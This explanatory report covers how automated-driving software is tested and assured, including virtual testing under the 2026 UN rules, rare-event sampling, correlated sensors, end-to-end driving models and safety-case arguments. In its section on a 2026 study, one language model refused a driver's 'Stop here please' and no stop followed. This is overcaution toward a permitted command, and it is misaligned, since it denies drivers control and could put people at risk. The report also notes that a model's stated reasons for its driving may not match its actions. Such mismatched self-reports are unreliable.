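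In October, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. It applies to whole environments, in open and closed loop, and excludes the validation of individual models, such as sensor models. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) sets out what the maker of a sensor model should document to show that the model is credible within a given simulator.

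### Virtual testing under the UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles that require validated virtual test environments (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One version is a global technical regulation, GTR 26 (document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139), which countries can incorporate into their own law. A parallel version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Those countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation was still a draft in early December.

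Under the global regulation, manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from an online register of vehicle rules. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, describes the draft's criteria for virtual testing. The manufacturer has to document:

- the scope and limitations of its simulation tools
- their assumptions and sources of uncertainty
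- estimates of numerical error
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any discrepancy between simulation and reality

Numerical error comes from the calculation itself. If a simulator updates the scene every 10 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres between updates, and the simulator might not register a collision if the car clips the corner of another vehicle. Repeating the run with half the interval shows whether the result depends on the interval.

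London writes that the draft requires quality in proportion to the risk and sets no minimum level of realism. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and would gain from strict requirements, but concedes that less detailed simulation is legitimate for some tasks. The rule suits a field with many kinds of simulator, but two authorities could reach different decisions about the same 1-metre error.

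Later UN documents add some detail. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs lists for 10 June, two weeks before the vote, would have manufacturers document the scope and limits of each toolchain separately. The European Commission proposed guidance for assessors who repeat some tests virtually. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, those tests should stay within the toolchain's capabilities. The full guidance document may not be adopted until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Numerical limits may take longer. At a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing under UN vehicle rules, participants had yet to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

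### Simulators that are themselves learned

In a conventional simulator, programmers specify the shapes, lighting and movements. A learned simulator, such as NVIDIA's OmniDreams, uses a model trained on data to generate what happens next. This can save a team from building every scene by hand, but the simulator then has the same problems as other learned components. For example, it has no written specification for how a flooded road should look, and engineers cannot tell from its weights whether it will depict one correctly.

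If the simulator and the planner were both trained on data without deep floods, the simulator may render every flood as a shallow puddle. The planner then passes because the simulator has the same gap in its training data, and the planner's handling of real floods remains untested.

The simulator's error rate also limits what a test can measure. Suppose the planner fails in one scene in 10,000, and the simulator distorts one scene in 100 badly enough to cause a false failure. A million simulated scenes then contain about 100 real failures and 10,000 false ones. Engineers can inspect the failures and discard the false ones, although this takes time. But when the planner passes because the simulator made a difficult scene easier, no failure prompts them to inspect the run.

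Replaying a recorded drive is a reasonable first check of the simulator. The team gives the simulator the opening seconds and the driver's steering and braking, then compares the generated scene with the recording. This tests only the actions the driver took. A new planner may brake earlier or swerve, so the team also needs staged drives in which a car does both at the same place. It should compare measured quantities, such as the positions of other cars according to lidar, because a realism score from another learned model could have the same gaps as the simulator.

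Until such checks cover the relevant conditions, a learned simulator is more useful for finding possible failures than for showing how rare they are. The team can reproduce a suspicious case on a track or look for it in recordings, but it has no comparable way to check a long series of simulated passes.

### Sampling rare dangerous events

Even a perfect simulator would waste most of its time on uneventful driving. Testers can instead simulate dangerous events far more often than they occur, and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. If f(x) is the probability of meeting scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

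p̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of runs and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A scenario that the test includes 500 times too often counts for one five-hundredth each time.

In a hypothetical example, one in 1,000 encounters on the road is a sudden cut-in, when another car moves into the lane just ahead. The tester includes a cut-in in half of 10,000 test runs.

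| Encounter | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 of 5,000 |
| Sudden cut-in | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 250 of 5,000 |

The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 20,000 encounters, with a standard error of about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs for the same precision, because 10,000 natural encounters would include only about ten cut-ins and probably no failures.

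The 6% is misleading, however, because it reflects only the failures that occurred. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06% in ordinary encounters, which is 12 times the overall estimate. A single ordinary failure would have raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 25 × 10⁻⁵. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that ordinary encounters are safe, and long test drives are well suited to providing it.

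Omitting a scenario from the test entirely is worse still. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a flooded road, the car drives into every flood, and the simulator includes no floods. Then q is zero for floods, and the true failure rate is 15 × 10⁻⁵, three times the estimate. More runs will not correct the estimate and will only make it look more precise. The formula is valid only if q is above zero for every scenario in which the car could fail.

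In importance sampling, testers often draw a tenth of the runs from the natural distribution of driving conditions. This keeps every weight at 10 or below, so no single failure can dominate the estimate, but it does little to uncover unknown dangers. If a flood occurs in about 1 in 10,000 natural runs, a set of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of including one, and only if the simulator can produce floods. Methods that automatically concentrate on failures already found can make the problem worse, because they may stop testing conditions that looked safe in a few early runs.

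The estimated failure rate also depends on f. If cut-ins are twice as common on the car's actual roads as the tester assumed, the estimate is half the true rate, however many runs the simulator completes.

### The car's own computer

Much simulation runs the driving software on ordinary computers, which is called software-in-the-loop testing. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers feed simulated sensor signals to the computer from the car. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car drives on a track while the simulator adds traffic. ISO includes all three methods in the scope of its draft for ISO/PAS 34506.

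A neural network can produce different outputs on the car's computer than on the one used for training. To save time and power, engineers often store the network's weights as 8-bit integers and run the arithmetic on specialised chips. Rounding might then lower a stop sign's confidence score from 0.503 to 0.497, and a car that acts only on scores above 0.5 would ignore the sign.

Small changes in a detector's output between the training computer and the car can decide whether it passes a release test. In the stop-sign test of Kläs and colleagues, a detector may miss at most 148 of 100,000 signs. Suppose a detector misses 120 on the training computer, and the version in the car finds 10 of those but misses 45 others, for a total of 155. The two versions agree on more than 99.9% of the images, but only the version on the training computer passes. The team should therefore run the final test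 on the exact version and chip that go into the car.

Delay matters as much as accuracy. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. The tester has to measure the whole delay, from the moment light reaches the camera to the moment brake pressure rises, and look at the longest delays as well as the average. If a computer processing ten frames per second usually takes 80 milliseconds per frame but takes 600 milliseconds for one frame in every 1,000, the long delay occurs about every 100 seconds, and the car travels more than 8 metres during it. Long delays are most likely when the computer is hot or many objects are in view, so a crowded junction on a summer day is a better test than an empty road.

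Data from different sensors must also be aligned in time. If two cars approach each other at 50 km/h each, the gap between them closes by 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds. If the software combines a lidar scan with a camera image taken 50 milliseconds earlier, it may place the oncoming car in two positions and report two cars, even though both sensors work correctly.

### Two channels that fail together

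Many cars use separate sensing channels so that one can detect what the other misses. How much this helps depends on whether the channels fail independently, and Gottschalk and colleagues show how to calculate the effect. For two channels with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ between their misses, the probability that both miss is

P(both) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

The table uses p = 0.001.

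| Correlation | Both channels miss | Compared with independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | About 100 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | About 600 times |

With a correlation of only 0.01, adding the second channel reduces misses by a factor of about 90, compared with 1,000 if there were no correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, it prevents only 40% of misses.

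Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Giving the two networks different architectures hardly changed the correlation. Training them on different data lowered it more, from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters. In another experiment, showing each network the same digit from a different direction, to represent different sensors, reduced the correlation further, but not enough to treat the networks as independent. The tasks were much simpler than driving, and a lidar differs from a camera more than two views of one object do, but the results give no support for assuming independence.

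Bad weather can make the two channels' misses correlated even if the channels are independent within each kind of weather. Suppose each channel misses 0.01% of objects in clear conditions and 9% in heavy spray, and 1% of objects appear in spray. Each channel then misses about one object in 1,000 overall. But in spray, 0.81% of objects are missed by both channels, so the overall rate of double misses is about one in 12,000, roughly 80 times the rate expected if misses were independent overall. Testers should record both channels at once in spray, fog and low sun, and count the objects that both miss.

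Measuring the correlation saves little testing. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that it takes about 2.7 million paired cases to show that the correlation is low enough to justify a joint miss rate of one in a million. Testing the pair directly takes about 3 million cases without a double miss. A developer who wants to test less needs a physical reason to expect independence, such as a radar's ability to work in spray, and tests designed to find shared causes of misses.

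The rule for combining the channels also needs testing. If either channel can trigger braking and each raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, the car could brake in nearly 2% of them. If both must agree, false alarms become rarer, but the car won't brake if either channel misses an obstacle. Engineers also cover a camera or disconnect a lidar on a test track to check that the car detects the loss and slows down or stops in time.

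### When one model drives the car

An end-to-end model replaces the separate stages with one network, and a vision-language-action model also accepts language. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes the usual design, in which one part encodes the images, a language model combines them with an instruction, and a decoder produces the actions. Such a model may not contain a stop-sign detector, in which case testers have no detector errors to count.

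An end-to-end model can still be tested on the car's behaviour. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a detector could miss at most one stop sign in 20,000, and one missed sign in 100 led to a collision. For an end-to-end model, the tester can apply the same limit to failures to stop at the line, and 60,000 independent approaches without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the model meets it. If the tester counted only collisions, the limit would be one in 2 million approaches, and the test would need 6 million. Requirements about visible behaviour, such as stopping at the line or keeping a minimum distance from cyclists, therefore recover much of the reduction in testing that the component target provided. But each approach now has to be a closed-loop run, or at least a recorded approach on which the tester can check that the planned path shows braking.

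A car may stop correctly at a stop sign for the wrong reason. The model may have learned to stop at junctions of a certain shape, or when the car ahead stops. A tester can check this by running each simulated approach twice, with and without the sign, and keeping everything else the same. If the car stops both times with no other reason to do so, it did not depend on the sign. Moving the sign to an unfamiliar junction tests for the opposite error, which is failing to stop when a sign is present. Testers can easily do these paired runs in a simulator, but they would be nearly impossible on a public road.

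Some end-to-end models also output detected objects or a map, which the team can test like the output of a separate detector. These outputs help the team find the cause of a failure, but they do not prove that the model uses them to drive. A model might detect a stop sign correctly and still fail to stop. If a model explains its driving in words, the explanation may not match what the car does either, so the tester has to compare the two, for example by checking whether a car that announces a stop actually stops.

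Engineers can also still test timing, behaviour on the target computer and coverage of the ODD. For small steering networks, bound propagation can also compute limits on the output. Engineers can still test a separate emergency brake with its own sensors as a component, provided that the end-to-end model cannot override it.

Delay is a particular concern in models with a language component. Li and colleagues explain that some of these models generate actions one token at a time, like words in a sentence, so the delay grows with the number of values in each action. Other designs are faster because they produce all the values in a single pass.

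### The 2026 appraisal of language models in vehicles

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested general-purpose language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that converts speech to text and prompts a language model to choose a script for the car to carry out, such as one for changing lane. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking.

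| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105.1 s | 1.5 km |

Even the shortest average delay would add 25 metres of travel at 50 km/h before the car responded. That may be acceptable for "find a parking space near the exit" but not for an urgent stop. When the speaker told the car "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a refusal and no stop followed, while the other three models selected a stop.

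The team also compared the models' choices with those of a simple keyword rule. GPT-5.2 matched the rule most often, in 21 of 30 cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo least often, in 17. These figures are not accuracy rates, because the rule is questionable. It maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, and all four models made the same choice.

Several errors began before the language model received any text. In the Claude run, the speech recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system chose to change lanes to the left. In the Gemini run, the recogniser transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", but the system chose to stop, which happened to be right. Testing the language model with typed commands would have missed both problems. The system needs a rule for unclear speech, such as asking the driver to repeat the command.

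Feakins and colleagues present the experiment as proof that such failures can happen, not as a measure of how often they do. Thirty commands are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Their conclusion that models which reason step by step are entirely unsuitable for cars is too strong, because the evidence comes mainly from one model in one configuration. A smaller model that runs on the car's own computer might still be suitable, but the developer would have to measure its longest delay there.

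A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has little control over its training data and cannot apply dataset requirements to images and text it has never seen. It therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished system, runtime monitors and limits on what the model may command. If the model can choose a destination or a gentler driving style but separate software controls steering and braking, the model does not have to respond as fast as those controls require.

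Regulators have only begun to consider what extra tests end-to-end systems need. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group on automated driving first identify the problems specific to these systems, then decide whether the new rules need amending. Japan's paper raised concerns about limited insight into the systems' decisions, difficulty reproducing their behaviour and difficulty finding the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the group's next session, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague.

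## Arguing that the evidence is sufficient

Before release, a stop-sign detector has requirements, dataset reports, counts of missed signs, performance curves for fog, and simulation results. None of these alone shows that the detector is safe enough. An assurance argument links them in a chain of claims and evidence so that someone who did not build the detector can check each step. This argument then becomes part of the safety case for the whole car.

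### An argument for the stop-sign detector

Kläs and colleagues start from the top claim that, on public streets in Germany, the probability that the detector misses a stop sign without giving a warning is below 0.002. A miss that the detector marks as doubtful does not count, because the car can respond by slowing down, switching to a simpler second channel or asking the driver to take over.

The top claim holds only in a stated context, which includes the streets, the camera, the exact version of the network, the computer it runs on and what the car does after a warning. Sub-claims support the top claim, and each has its own evidence and weak points.

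| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 0.002 follows from the risk allowed for the car | Hazard analysis and encounter rates | The car meets more stop signs than the analysis assumed |
| The detector misses few enough signs on German streets | Misses counted in 100,000 unseen images | Many of the images show the same signs |
| The car rarely uses the detector outside its intended conditions | Fleet data and expert estimates | Germany introduces a new stop-sign design |
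| The monitor flags a known share of the misses | Tests of the monitor on missed signs | The warning comes too late for the car to brake |
| The car notices when it leaves Germany | Position tests near the border | The car loses its satellite signal |
| The labels are accurate enough | Experts relabel a random sample | The experts overlook the same signs as the annotators |

Safety engineers call a doubt about a safety argument a defeater. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. For example, a sign detector might miss 1% of the signs in a new set of images, more than the claim allows. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if the developers chose the network using the test images, the miss count is still correct, but it no longer measures performance on unseen images. Reviewers overlook this second kind more easily because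 no test result looks bad.

Many teams draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. This makes it easy to spot a claim with nothing beneath it, but not weak evidence, because a circle labelled "test report" looks the same whether the report covers 100 images or 100,000.

### AMLAS and the kinds of evidence

Developers can start a safety argument from ready-made patterns. The best known come from AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. In each of its six stages, the team does the required work and then fills in an argument pattern with its own claims and evidence.

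| Stage | What the team argues for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Scoping | What the detector does in the car, and which safety requirements it inherits |
| Safety requirements | That limits on the model's errors, if met, satisfy those requirements |
| Data | That the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | That the choice of network and training settings was sound |
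| Verification | That the trained network meets its limits on data the developers did not use |
| Deployment | That it still does so inside the car, with monitoring of its inputs and outputs |

A completed pattern can still contain a false claim. In the BSI case, the argument for the requirements stage would have to include the claim that a mean average precision of 0.90 satisfies the three safety requirements. The counterexamples given earlier defeat that claim. Reviewers can use the pattern to identify which claims to check, but they have to find the counterexamples themselves.

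Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 also covers assurance arguments, including the categories of evidence that can support them. Different kinds of evidence are worth keeping apart because a large amount of one kind cannot make up for a lack of another. A miss count is direct evidence of performance. An analysis of why the detector misses half-covered signs is evidence about a particular weakness. Training records for annotators are evidence about the process. Training makes good labels more likely, but the records do not show how many labels are wrong. Results from a runtime monitor support a claim about what happens after the detector fails.

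Kläs and colleagues reviewed AMLAS and similar proposals and found that none estimated how shortfalls in the data affect the failure rate. AMLAS requires a team to justify and document any such shortfall. But if a team reports only that 0.1% of the labels are wrong, readers can't tell whether the test result still holds. Most of the proposals also treated monitors qualitatively.

### From 149 misses to 64

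Kläs and colleagues fill this gap by combining all these factors in one inequality. They start from the basic binomial test, in which a detector must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images to show with 0.9999 confidence that its miss rate is below 0.002.

**Use outside the intended conditions.** Let *u* be the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, and *o* the probability that the car is using the detector outside its intended conditions. Without a representative sample from outside those conditions, Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. The probability of a dangerous miss is then at most

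u · (1 − o) + o.

They set *o* to 0.0005, an estimate that in practice would come from fleet data and expert judgement. To keep the total at or below 0.002, the test has to show

u ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

This lowers the permitted number of misses to about 105. Because signs and streets change, *o* grows over time, and once it reaches 0.002, no test result can support the claim.

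The sum can also be written as 1 − (1 − u)(1 − o), since the detector is safe only if it is within its conditions and does not miss the sign. At least one circulating version of the paper misprints this expression at the end of Equation 4 as 1 − u · (1 − o), without the bar that turns *u* into its complement. With the example's values, the misprinted formula gives a probability of a dangerous miss of 0.9985 instead of 0.002.

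**Credit for a monitor.** Let *d* be the share of misses that the monitor is sure to flag. The bound becomes

u · (1 − o − d) + o.

In the example, the monitor flags 85 of 200 missed signs, or 42.5%. With so few cases, the lower bound at a confidence of 0.9999 is only about 0.30. The test limit rises to 0.0015 / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0021, which permits about 160 misses. (The exact factor is (1 − o)(1 − d), but the difference is negligible here.)

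The example is slightly inconsistent, because a detector that passes this test cannot miss 200 signs. If the monitor flagged the same share of 160 missed signs, the lower bound would be about 0.29 and the limit would hardly change. A much better detector would be a bigger problem for the argument, because it would miss too few signs to test the monitor on.

**Credit for location checks.** As described earlier, a position check detects 49.5% of all use outside the intended conditions. Only the remaining 50.5% of *o* then counts against the detector, and the limit rises again:

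u ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0025.

The argument relies on the monitor to flag some of the signs the detector misses, so the detector alone may now miss more signs than the top claim allows. The claim therefore depends as much on the monitor as on the detector.

**Label errors.** Kläs and colleagues expect annotators and the detector to overlook many of the same signs, because images that are hard to label are usually hard for the detector too. They therefore make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label is a real miss that the test did not count, and add the label-error rate to the measured miss rate. A label-error rate of 0.001 leaves only half of the original 0.002 for measured misses, so the detector must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149.

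The table combines the steps. The paper gives miss counts only for the test on its own, and the other counts come from the same binomial formula.

| Included in the calculation | Limit on the test failure rate | Misses permitted | Limit with label errors of 0.001 | Misses permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 148 | 0.0010 | 63 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | About 105 | 0.0005 | About 25 |
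| Also the monitor | 0.0021 | About 160 | 0.0011 | About 75 |
| Also location checks | 0.0025 | About 190 | 0.0015 | About 105 |

Label quality matters more here than either safety mechanism. At a label error rate of 0.002, a detector that missed nothing would still fail the basic test. Even a rate of 0.001 is ambitious, since the strict count by Penquitt and colleagues found that the missing boxes in Cityscapes came to 3.6% of the original labels.

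Proving how often annotators overlook stop signs is also laborious. The test set contains only images that annotators labelled as showing a stop sign, so it excludes the signs they overlooked. Experts have to search the remaining images for those signs. To show with a confidence of 0.9999 that the annotators overlooked fewer than one sign in 1,000, the experts would have to check about 9,200 real stop signs and find that the annotators had labelled every one.

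### What happens to the overall confidence

The final limit depends on five estimates: the miss rate, the use outside the intended conditions, the monitor's detection rate, the effect of the location check and the label-error rate. Kläs and colleagues keep the confidence at 99.99% throughout. But if each of the five bounds has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.05%, so the guaranteed confidence in the combined result is only 99.95%.

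For measured quantities, correcting this requires 99.998% confidence in each bound, which lowers the number of misses permitted in the basic test by only about five.

Expert estimates are harder to check. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. An expert whose bounds hold 99.99% of the time would be wrong once in 10,000 estimates, and nobody has a record of 10,000 such estimates to compare against. If the bound on use outside the intended conditions warrants only 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the whole result is slightly below 95%, however many images the team tests.

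A developer can report the expert estimates separately and show how much the argument depends on them. If *o* is 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the final limit in the example falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0021, before accounting for label errors. A detector with 120 misses would pass either way, but one with 180 would pass only if the experts' estimate of 0.0005 were right.

### A numerical target or as low as reasonably practicable

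Kläs and colleagues place this calculation in one of two branches under the top of the argument. The other branch follows the principle from British safety law that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It requires developers to adopt every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The numerical target can come from one of several criteria. Minimum endogenous mortality takes the death rate of the age group least likely to die and allows a new technology to raise it by only a small fraction. A positive risk balance requires the technology to cause less harm than it prevents, for example fewer injuries than human drivers cause. The 0.002 in the example is only an illustration and is 40 times looser than the limit of one in 20,000 in the earlier vehicle-level calculation.

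A target alone gives a developer no reason to keep making improvements after meeting it. Suppose a detector passes with 120 misses, 50 of them caused by street lamps shining into the lens at night. A cheap lens hood would prevent those 50, and ALARP requires it even though the detector already meets the target. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a function that warns an operator of a rare danger. Even an unreliable warning is better than none, so the target might be very loose, and a developer could meet it with little effort.

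ALARP on its own has the opposite weakness. If every remaining improvement is very expensive, a developer could stop at a miss rate of one in ten and truthfully say that nothing more was reasonable. The numerical target prevents this because a car that does not meet it cannot go on the road. What counts as "reasonable" is also very open to dispute, especially between a company that wants to launch and an assessor who does not pay for the extra work.

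Using both ALARP and a quantitative target also lets the argument include work that yields no failure rate. Careful design and analysis remove faults but do not show how often the remaining faults will cause a failure, so they belong in the ALARP branch. Specification, testing and operation supply the numbers for the target. Kläs and colleagues consider ALARP insufficient for data quality because making labels accurate enough that their errors can be ignored would usually cost more than is reasonable. The calculation therefore has to include the remaining label errors.

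### Putting a number on confidence in the argument

A statistical bound accounts for bad luck in the sample, but not for the possibility that the images are unrepresentative or that somebody misread a requirement. Some researchers propose accounting for these doubts by giving each claim a probability of being true and using these to calculate the probability of the top claim.

The case for assigning probabilities to claims is that people are poor at combining doubts in their heads. Suppose the top claim depends on ten sub-claims, and the reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is about 60%. In the worst case, it is 50%. A reader who saw ten well-supported claims would probably have guessed higher. Reviewers can also use the probabilities to find where further work would help most, since raising one sub-claim from 70% to 95% increases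 the overall probability far more than raising another from 95% to 99%.

One objection to putting numbers on confidence is that a reviewer's 95% is an opinion, which nobody can check against a record of similar claims about similar detectors. The doubts are also rarely independent, because one badly chosen set of recording routes can undermine the miss rate, the monitor's detection rate and the estimate of label errors at once. Describing this dependence takes many more numbers. In a Bayesian network, a standard tool for the purpose, a claim that depends on ten yes-or-no sub-claims can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, and a claim that depends on 20 can need more than a million. Simpler combination rules need fewer probabilities because they make assumptions, which somebody then has to defend.

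Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they could produce implausible results. They recommended further validation before anyone relied on such a method to decide whether to put a critical system into service. That advice still seems right for release decisions. Rough numbers are useful for finding the weakest sub-claim, as long as nobody uses the final figure as a pass mark.

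Waymo measures many aspects of safety separately and then weighs the results by judgement. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that nobody can currently add up the risks from very different sources of harm in a single calculation.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

Developers often support a safety argument with explanations of what a network responded to. A common kind is a heatmap that marks the pixels that most influenced a detection. Even if the heatmap highlights the stop sign, the detector may not be working for the right reason.

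A simple way to check a heatmap method is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some widely used methods fail this check. Even with a sound method, ten convincing heatmaps are weak evidence if the developer picked them from thousands.

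An explanation is useful as evidence when it yields a prediction that a test could refute. If the detector relies on the sign, then painting over the sign in an image should remove the detection, while painting over the pole or the road markings should not. A team can try this on 1,000 images and count the exceptions. The test does not change the measured miss rate, but few exceptions would support the sub-claim that detections depend on the sign and not on the junction, which matters when the car drives in new places.

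Explanations also help engineers find out why the detector missed a sign. Once they have repaired the detector, the evidence for the argument is the test that shows the repair worked, whether or not the explanation was correct.

An argument for a vision-language-action model replaces the sub-claim about missed signs with one about failures to stop at the line. Further sub-claims have to cover the model's longest delay and the limits that separate software places on its commands. Much of the argument can rely on a separate emergency brake, because engineers can test it without understanding the model. The model's own explanations count as evidence only after engineers have compared them with its driving, as described earlier.

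### Waymo's twelve criteria and who applies them

Waymo has published how it decides on a release. *Safe to Deploy* explains that Waymo's safety framework contains the methods and the decision process, while its safety case documents the framework and tests whether the framework works. Twelve criteria form the branches of the safety case.

| Criterion | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether the hazard analyses are complete and the resulting measures are in place |
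| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their tests, and the risk this leaves |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others cause, compared with a reference model of driving behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
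| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | How often the car breaks traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
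| Risk management | Whether risks above "very low" are resolved on time |
| Field safety | New dangers seen in operation, and whether to suspend the service |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, while others measure whether the company has finished its work. None measures a single component. A weak stop-sign detector would show up in several of them, including unmet requirements, broken traffic rules and predicted collisions.

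Three groups take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the new release's results. A steering committee of senior technical and business leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets beforehand and the release afterwards.

The board also decides how to release the cars. It can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, limit the total mileage or allot more of it to some cities. A limit on mileage reduces the expected number of crashes, but it does not make any single journey safer. If a release causes one serious crash per 10 million miles, a limit of 1 million miles reduces the expected number to 0.1, while the risk to a pedestrian who meets one of the cars stays the same.

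Favarò and colleagues give no criterion formal priority, and write that a single poor indicator seldom decides whether software is released, although single events have blocked releases. Their paper gives no numerical targets because, they argue, industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines, but not which results would stop a release. The recall over flooded roads suggests that software can pass such a review with a serious hazard still in it.

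### Arguments written to confirm what the developer wants

People who have spent years on a system are likely to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found in 2009 that those responsible had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after the type had flown for 30 years.

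A test report can have the same bias, but an argument is more open to it because its writer chooses the claims as well as the evidence. For example, a developer worried about half-covered signs can leave out a claim about them.

One response is to have someone other than the developers write or check the argument. At Waymo, a team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case, independently of the people who developed the methods. The owners of the methods check the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This guards against self-deception better than against commercial pressure, since all these people work for the company that wants to launch. An external assessor has less to gain from the launch but usually knows less about the system, and may depend on the manufacturer for future work.

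Independent reviewers need time and access to look for counter-evidence, because their independence helps little if they only check that every claim has a document attached. For the stop-sign detector, a separate team could get two weeks to find signs that the detector misses, with a reward for each new cause of misses. If the team finds 12 causes in the first week and one in the second, the developer has some reason to think that few easily found causes remain. If it finds another 12 in the second week, the safety argument is not ready. Waymo similarly measures the rate at which it discovers new dangerous scenarios. This rate depends on how hard people look, so it is only meaningful if the effort stays constant.

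Field results are the best check on a biased safety argument. If a safety case predicts two minor collisions per million miles and the fleet has six, something in the argument is wrong, whoever wrote it. Waymo compares its predictions with field results. But these results come only after people have been exposed to the risk, and for rare harm such as deaths they take a very long time. None exist before a first release, so the main safeguards against bias at that stage have to be independence and the search for counter-evidence.

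### What the UN rules of June 2026 require

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 require a safety case in any country that applies them. In March, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

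Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes the safety case as central to the regulation. The manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, and must run a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent internal and external audits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) confirms that the adopted rules include audited safety management and the standard of no unreasonable risk, and reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

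The two versions take effect in different ways:

- **UN Regulation 185** counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations. It would then enter into force at once, around 30 January 2027. A country that objects is not bound by it. (UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.)
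- **Global technical regulation 26** has no single starting date for manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that the vote formally establishes the regulation, after which each country begins its own process to adopt all or part of it.

Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the global text into its own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. China said in January that it was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft (GlobalAutoRegs).

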